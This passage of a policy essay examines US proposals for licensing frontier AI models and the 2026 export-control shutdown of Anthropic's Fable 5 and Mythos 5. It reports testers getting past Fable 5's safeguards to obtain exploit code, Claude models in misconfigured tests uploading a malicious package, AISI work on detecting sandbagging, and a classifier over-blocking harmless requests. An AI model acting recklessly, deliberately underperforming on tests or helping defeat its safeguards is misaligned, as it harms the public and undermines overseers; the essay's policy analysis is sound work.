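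Now suppose they make 2,000 attempts and get through once. The observed failure rate is within the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as three in 100,000 or as high as two in 1,000, so neither Northfield nor the authority can prove its case. If Northfield has to prove that Heron meets the limit, the authority will refuse permission or ask for more tests. If the authority has to prove that Heron exceeds the limit, Heron goes on sale.

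A licence and a power to block differ largely in who has to prove the case. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, which contains only a power to block, the Secretary of Commerce would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports a blocking order. When there is little evidence, as is often the case for frontier models, who bears the burden may matter more than the exact limit.

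The statistics also cover only the kinds of attempt the testers made. If a user later finds a trick that defeats the safeguards every time and posts it online, the measured failure rate is no longer a good estimate of how often the safeguards will fail.

Legislators must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If Heron would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected harm is $5 billion and it passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $50 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic proposes asking whether a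 model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards active, without weighing its benefits. This test is simpler, but somebody must still decide what "significant" means.

### The decision, and what happens when it is late

The authority can approve Heron, refuse it or approve it with conditions. In *Certified Safe*, an approved model receives a "deployment card" that sets the legal conditions of its release, along with instructions for keeping it safe and secure afterwards. Heron's card might forbid Northfield to publish the weights, restrict the strongest cyber functions to verified security researchers and limit the first month to 10,000 users. Conditions like these are useful when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the pathogen tests, because the authority can learn more without exposing everyone to the model.

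OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not decide whether a model is released. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission.

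Suppose the deadline is 60 days, but CAISI needs 80 because three companies have applied at once. Under OpenAI's rule, Heron goes on sale with a quarter of the work unfinished. With a 30-day extension, CAISI finishes in time. With no deadline, CAISI could also finish, but nothing would stop the review from taking 200 days. How much such delays matter depends partly on what rivals abroad do in the meantime.

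### Appeals

Under the FRONTIER Act, Northfield would not need permission to release Heron, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its training, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would first have to warn Northfield and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The bill also sets out a detailed appeal procedure.

The process would begin with a provisional order. Northfield would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, so by then the Secretary would need to replace it with a final order supported by a written finding. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

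Northfield could not go to court until the final order was issued, except to argue that the law was unconstitutional, so Heron could be off the market for about six weeks before a judge saw the case. The official running the earlier hearing could be someone the Secretary had chosen. The court would have to move quickly, but the order would normally stay in force while it did. The judge could overturn the order only on grounds such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful, which would be easier for the government than having to persuade the judge that Heron is dangerous.

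Anthropic offers legislators an option that reverses this order. The agency would have to win a lawsuit before imposing a penalty or a ban, although it might use temporary measures in an emergency. Another option would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own assessment of the danger. These limits would make it harder for an official to punish a disfavoured company. They would also let Northfield keep selling Heron while a court worked through technical evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits because the rules would cover it.

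### Monitoring and withdrawal

Northfield's obligations continue after Heron goes on sale. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. A private verifier that no longer stood by a favourable assessment would have seven days to say so.

The authority must also decide which changes to Heron require another review. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it may count as a "substantial modification", which would require the developer to publish a new report. A licensing law could require developers to reapply after the same changes, so that Northfield could not get a cautious version approved and then add the dangerous features without another review.

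An order to withdraw Heron needs to cover closely related models, or Northfield could evade it by altering Heron slightly and renaming it. The bill's emergency orders would extend to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on Heron's outputs. But they would bind only Northfield, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. The order would not cover the start-up that distilled Heron independently. The Secretary could not issue a separate order against the start-up either, because its model used only 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

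### Which moment should the licence govern?

If Heron needs a licence only for release, Northfield can use it internally for months without approval. Accidents in security tests during the summer of 2026 show why this matters. Anthropic disclosed four of them between 30 July and 9 September. Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

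A licensing law would require more tests of this kind, which might create more chances for such accidents. The authority would therefore need rules on how evaluators isolate a model, and these would have to apply well before it decides on release.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A release licence could encourage companies to keep models internal. If Northfield expected a refusal, it could choose not to apply and still use Heron to write its software and design its next model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. *Certified Safe* had already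 named unsanctioned internal deployment as a challenge for its scheme.

Dario Amodei's proposals moved in this direction over the year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. By the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

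Several of these controls apply long before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training as well as release. A significantly more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one, according to the investor's newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). If Northfield produced such a model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of each cycle, although older models could keep helping during it.

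Anthropic has started with a shorter, voluntary wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Constantin reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. The company also delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. These steps show that a developer can work with such limits, but a company can abandon a voluntary wait whenever it becomes inconvenient.

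For the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security, rather than capping the compute used for research. This gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards, because doing so would let them continue. Parekh describes this rule, combined with the power to block training, as "close to a license to train".

An authority can judge different things at each stage. Before training, it can examine Northfield's security and its plans for stopping if something goes wrong, but it has no model to test. Once Heron exists, the authority can test what the model does and whether Northfield can contain it. Before release, the main additional question is what people outside Northfield might do with it.

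The start of internal use is probably the most valuable time to check a model, because that is when anyone can first test the finished model, and most of the danger comes later. It is also the hardest stage to license, because a laboratory may try many versions of a model in a week, and officials could not rule on each one without taking over the management of its research. Embedded evaluators with the power to call for a halt would suit this stage better. A formal licence would be required only for the few large steps: a major training run, the first wide internal use of a much stronger model, and release.

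### The American proposals compared

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for a security review agency after the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June. Congress would create the agency by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI and safeguards against capture. Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture the agency, but argues that the current situation is worse because one company's unverified claims about another's model can determine what the government does. Rasser also wants a path towards mutual recognition among allies, which could spare developers from repeating reviews in several countries.

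| Proposal | Trigger | Evaluator | Power to refuse | Time limits and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for larger developers | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | No permission needed, but the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order of up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders; hearing, then federal court |
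| OpenAI's blueprint, June | The most capable models, before public release | CAISI | None | Deadline set by law, after which the developer may release; no refusal to appeal against |
| Amodei's principles, November | Frontier models, from the start of training or internal use | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | Can block training and release | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next; defined administrative process |
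| Rasser's review agency, July | Frontier models that raise national security questions | A new agency created by statute | Emergency remedies in proportion to the problem | A standardised process with safeguards against capture |

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent the kind of improvised order that prompted Rasser's article. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to restrict a model on other grounds, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

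Of these four, only the FRONTIER Act is a bill. It began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, but the revised version would not.

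Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, which would still need the president's signature.

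## What happened when the US government began controlling releases in 2026?

Before any of these bills reached a vote, the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market and a private request to delay the general launch of one of OpenAI's. Both interventions came in June 2026, within a month of an order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing power. They are the closest the country has come to trying licensing, although nobody had published rules for it.

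### From testing agreements to a cancelled ceremony

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024 and had since updated them. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Developers often gave the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none, which reveal more about what the underlying model can do. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, described a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first to beat China.

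The White House then drafted an executive order that would have formalised this testing. Most of the draft, which Gizmodo published in full, dealt with the government's own cyber defences, but one section invited developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before wider release. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR Group's *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026).

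Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

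Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, trace the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks reportedly said parts of the industry worried that a voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. The objection about rival states was therefore enough to temporarily stop a scheme that no developer had to join. Not all of Trump's supporters agreed with it. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

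The 90-day review period would have burdened reviewers as well as developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have six models under review at any one time if every review took the full 90 days, or two if the limit were 30 days.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft despite such drawbacks. They argued that if a serious AI cyber threat arose without a settled procedure in place, the White House would have to improvise under political pressure and would probably overreach. They published this argument on 26 May, 17 days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic.

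### What the June order allows

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It cut the government's access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a covered frontier model. The benchmark is classified. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

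Just Security points out that the government's 30-day review comes before release to the trusted partners, who may then have privileged access for an indefinite period. A developer could therefore finish the review on time and still wait much longer before selling its model to everyone else. Some press reports had described the 30 days as coming before public release.

The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. The firm also warned that voluntary schemes tend to become an expected standard once most of an industry takes part, so a company that stays out may face informal pressure.

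Section 3(c) of the order was meant to calm fears of licensing. It provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft contained the same disclaimer. The disclaimer limits only how officials may read that section. It took no existing power away from any department, including the Commerce Department, which already ran the country's export controls.

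### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Bloomberg reported that the letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

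Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, usually issues rules that apply to every exporter of a product. With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

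The letter also avoided much of the usual review inside government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

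The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking users' locations would not have been enough, because the order barred access for a Canadian visiting Texas but not for an American living in Paris. With hundreds of millions of users and the order already in force, the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

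Some of the people who lost access were working on security. The order cut off the UK's AISI while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

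### Two accounts of the security finding

Both sides agree that outside testers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much danger this revealed and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

Lutnick's letter described the risk in general terms. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sacks, who had left the White House, publicly gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the safeguards could fail in a way that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the government turned to export controls as a last resort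 after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, describes a narrow weakness that had exposed a few minor software flaws, all already known. According to Anthropic, the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company also says that it worked with the US government, AISI and private testers before launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them.

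At the end of the month, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It identified the testers as researchers at Amazon and acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If those tests were sound, Chinese military intelligence would have had access to this particular ability even without Fable 5.

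Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, because safeguards may be strong in general and still have one dangerous gap. But the government has not published an evaluation showing such a gap.

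The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how severe this finding was, though nearly all of it comes from the company, which was losing sales. Still, an official who saw outsiders get past the safeguards within days of release might reasonably have worried about what they would find next. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats the safeguards broadly. But it argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled models over such weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases.

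It remains unclear whether officials gave a proper warning. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when the department had first raised its concerns, whether it had requested a voluntary pause, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what would have to happen for the restriction to end. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

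### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited group. Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie, 2026). The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had evaluated the "diversion risks" and noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases.

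For four more days, some users could use the version with fewer safeguards, but nobody could use Fable 5, the version built for the general public. This makes sense if the government trusted a short list of users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, Lutnick withdrew it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to help write standards for later models. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026),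 but that standard is too vague for another developer to test its own model against.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but rejected harmless programming requests more often than before. The company said it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help the evaluators, and supply computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work, but the government ended the dispute with more cooperation than it had asked of any developer in the June order.

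### Is using a hosted model an export?

The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Its lawyers had to apply rules that mostly concern goods, software and technical information to a service that runs on a company's servers. Four provisions matter most. Lutnick relied on the first two, and the other two affect whether the order was lawful.

| Provision | What it does | The difficulty |
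|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | Allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | The statute also has an interagency and public notice process, and the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed it |
| 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) | Allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries | The order covered foreign nationals from every country |
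| 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b) | Treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export" | A user of a hosted model receives neither its weights nor its source code |
| 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 | Exempts software that is already in wide circulation | Anthropic might have been able to claim the exemption |

The dispute is mainly about whether using a model remotely from abroad counts as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, a computer on the provider's side runs the model and sends back an answer, so the user never holds a copy of the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls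 to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control such access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Commerce had a plausible legal framework, at least at first sight. Controls fit model weights best, but ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff.

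Rozenshtein also described a theory under which the regulations could apply to ordinary users. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explains how to carry out an attack might meet that definition, even though the model never leaves the server. To justify blocking all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, so the legal question would depend on the same disputed facts as the security question.

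Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which could draw on the letter's text, is more sceptical. The letter named the two models but did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items those answers would help to produce. This makes the theory about answers harder to use in the letter's defence.

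The essay also considers the argument that access amounts to release because a foreign laboratory could distil the model from its answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chat with Fable 5 an export. BIS also stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

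Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that reason to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. These arguments suggest that the government has fairly secure authority to stop Anthropic from sending weights abroad, but weak authority to stop ordinary foreign customers from using a hosted model.

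Only one lawsuit gave a court the chance to rule on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute.

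A week later the government lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* on whether access is an export. The government could issue another such letter and withdraw it before a judge could rule on the question.

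Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows how slow the courts can be. In February the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about military use of the company's models, and the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. About six months later, in late August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. The ruling did not concern export controls.

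### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whom it had identified to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later releases. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

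This delay of about 12 days resembled a pre-deployment licence more closely than the Anthropic order did. Anthropic's models were already on sale, so the order worked as a recall. With GPT-5.6, the government decided who could have the model before its public release, and OpenAI waited for the government's approval. But unlike an applicant for a real licence, OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no formal refusal to appeal against.

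OpenAI could legally have declined the request, but it had just seen the government switch off a competitor's best models. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order. After that, a developer could hardly treat the route as optional, regardless of section 3(c).

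The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. That seems to describe the summer accurately, but two cases are weak evidence of a settled system. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable abilities.

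Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, as the June order required, but did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework and to develop such rules in the open. Several senators had also written to ask for details.

Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. A public list of the NSA's cyber tests might help developers train their models to pass them, or help attackers learn which abilities the government fears most. Publishing the length of a review, the choice of trusted partners or the way a company can challenge a decision carries neither risk. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats similar models alike, which makes it harder to address the fear that officials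 will favour some companies over others.

### The accord of September

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration called "super intelligence", promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among them. Trump also issued an executive order. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

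*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Some of the audits are external, so the companies would not be the only judges of their own work. In June, however, the government had decided who could use a model, which an audit does not do. The accord moved official policy back towards voluntary promises but did not settle whether BIS could send another letter.

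The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Later proposals for binding rules came from outside the administration. Amodei set out principles for a law in November, and Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

### Would a statute have handled June better?

One purpose of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was to replace improvised orders of this kind.

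| | Letter of 12 June | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for acting | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warning to the developer | Disputed | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Evidence | Anthropic received only verbal evidence at first | Adequate evidence at a hearing, and a written finding for a final order |
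| What officials could restrict | Access by foreign nationals | Training, release or internal use |
| When it ends | No published criteria | After 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it |
| Access to a court | A customer sued after 11 days | Only after the final order, except for constitutional claims |

A statute would have helped most by giving the government a better choice of remedies. The government was worried about what Fable 5 could do in cyberattacks, but the export rule it used restricted access by users' nationality. It ended up cutting off everyone, including American hospitals and software firms. The problem was eventually fixed with a better filter for one kind of request. A licensing authority that could attach conditions might have ordered that fix, or restricted the model's cyber functions until Anthropic had finished it.

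A licence could also have given Anthropic some assurance in return for its cooperation. The company had let the government test its safeguards before launch, but it lost the right to serve its customers three days after launch. If testing brings no assurance, a developer has less reason to reveal a weakness that officials might later use against it. Under a licensing statute, a developer that passed the tests would hold a licence, and the authority would have to give grounds for revoking it, though it could still act on new evidence.

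The FRONTIER Act compares less favorably on speed and judicial review. The Anthropic order lasted 18 days, which would fit within the bill's provisional period, when a court could hear only constitutional claims. The bill might not have applied to Fable 5 at all. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which would put them below the bill's threshold.

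A statute also would not have settled how dangerous the finding was. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same thing, the risk was hardly catastrophic and the Secretary should have lost at the hearing, whereas the Secretary should have won if Sacks was right. Whoever decided the case would have seen both sides' tests, but would still have needed the technical expertise to judge them.

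The two interventions are also poor evidence of how long a routine licence would take or how much it would cost. They involved a new procedure, a government already in conflict with one of the companies, and delays of less than three weeks. Nobody knows whether they prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the models had stayed on sale.

Both companies also complied quickly. Anthropic disabled its models on the day it received the letter, and OpenAI agreed to a request without a public legal order. No developer has therefore tested the government's control over releases by refusing. A developer that refused might well have the better legal argument about hosted models, but it would have to risk criminal penalties to find out.

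## Do governments have the experts to judge a frontier model?

A licensing authority would face technical disputes like the one over Fable 5 whenever an application was difficult. To settle them, it would need staff who can test a model, access to the model, enough computing power to run the tests, and reliable methods for finding out what the model can do. A government can hire staff, buy computing power, and get access by paying, bargaining or passing a law. But nobody, including the laboratories, has reliable methods for every danger yet, so a government cannot buy them.

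### Staff and money

CAISI has about $15 million to spend in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of this, and the rest comes from a loan that CAISI is spending over two years. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, CAISI could afford about 40 technical employees if it spent money on nothing else.

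| | CAISI | UK AISI | Frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | £100 million to launch its forerunner in 2023 | Billions of dollars a year at the largest |
| Staff | Money for about 40 people at most | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Thousands at the largest |
| Technical pay | $195,200 at the top of the ordinary federal scale | About £65,000 to £145,000 in job advertisements of 2025 | Often more than $300,000 plus shares, in Anthropic's advertisements of 2025 |

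The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI many tasks, including writing standards, testing American and foreign models, and briefing the rest of the government. IFP calculated that doing all of this would cost $84 million a year, and that a minimal version would cost $26 million. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials prepared the request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed the White House in the spring. CAISI's tasks under the plan do not include licensing, so a licensing system would need money on top of these sums.

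Rep. Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. He told a House hearing in July that the real need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had proposed the larger sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have voted for the larger sum.

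At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said it is hard to recruit anyone into government and harder to recruit people who can test AI models, since they could easily earn more elsewhere. He wants experts to come for "tours of duty" rather than whole careers. NIST, CAISI's parent body, can already pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary pay scale allows, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites outside experts to join as guest researchers.

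Higher pay would not remove every obstacle. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director and, according to Axios, was pushed out after four days. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test results. Members of Congress have also asked how the administration can recruit technologists after firing so many in 2025. PYMNTS reports that they cited the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and a proposed cut of $325 million to NIST. People who accept a large pay cut to work in government usually want things like influence, independence or the right to publish in return, and special hiring powers will not bring them back if politicians take those away.

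The UK has recruited experts more successfully, even though its salaries are also far below those of the laboratories. Its institute hired senior researchers from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, AISI reported at the time. By the end of 2025, the UK government (2025) described its testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending on its institute as a share of the national budget. This suggests that the American shortage is more a political choice than a limit on what governments can do.

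### Access and computing power

CAISI and AISI can test unreleased models only because developers let them. Other agencies have had less access. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American power grids and hospitals, still could not use Mythos weeks after Anthropic had given it to selected organisations.

A licence would secure access to models more directly than any other remedy, because a developer that refused access would not get permission to release. But the law would have to specify the kind of access. Sending questions to the finished product reveals less than testing a version without safeguards, and neither reveals what happened during training. Inspectors who can see the training records, the model's private reasoning and the weights have more ways to check whether the model is hiding an ability. AISI has run exercises to compare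 ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Computing power matters because a model often does better when it has longer to work. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable models appeared, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A regulator that could afford only short tests might approve a model that is dangerous when used by someone who can pay for more computing.

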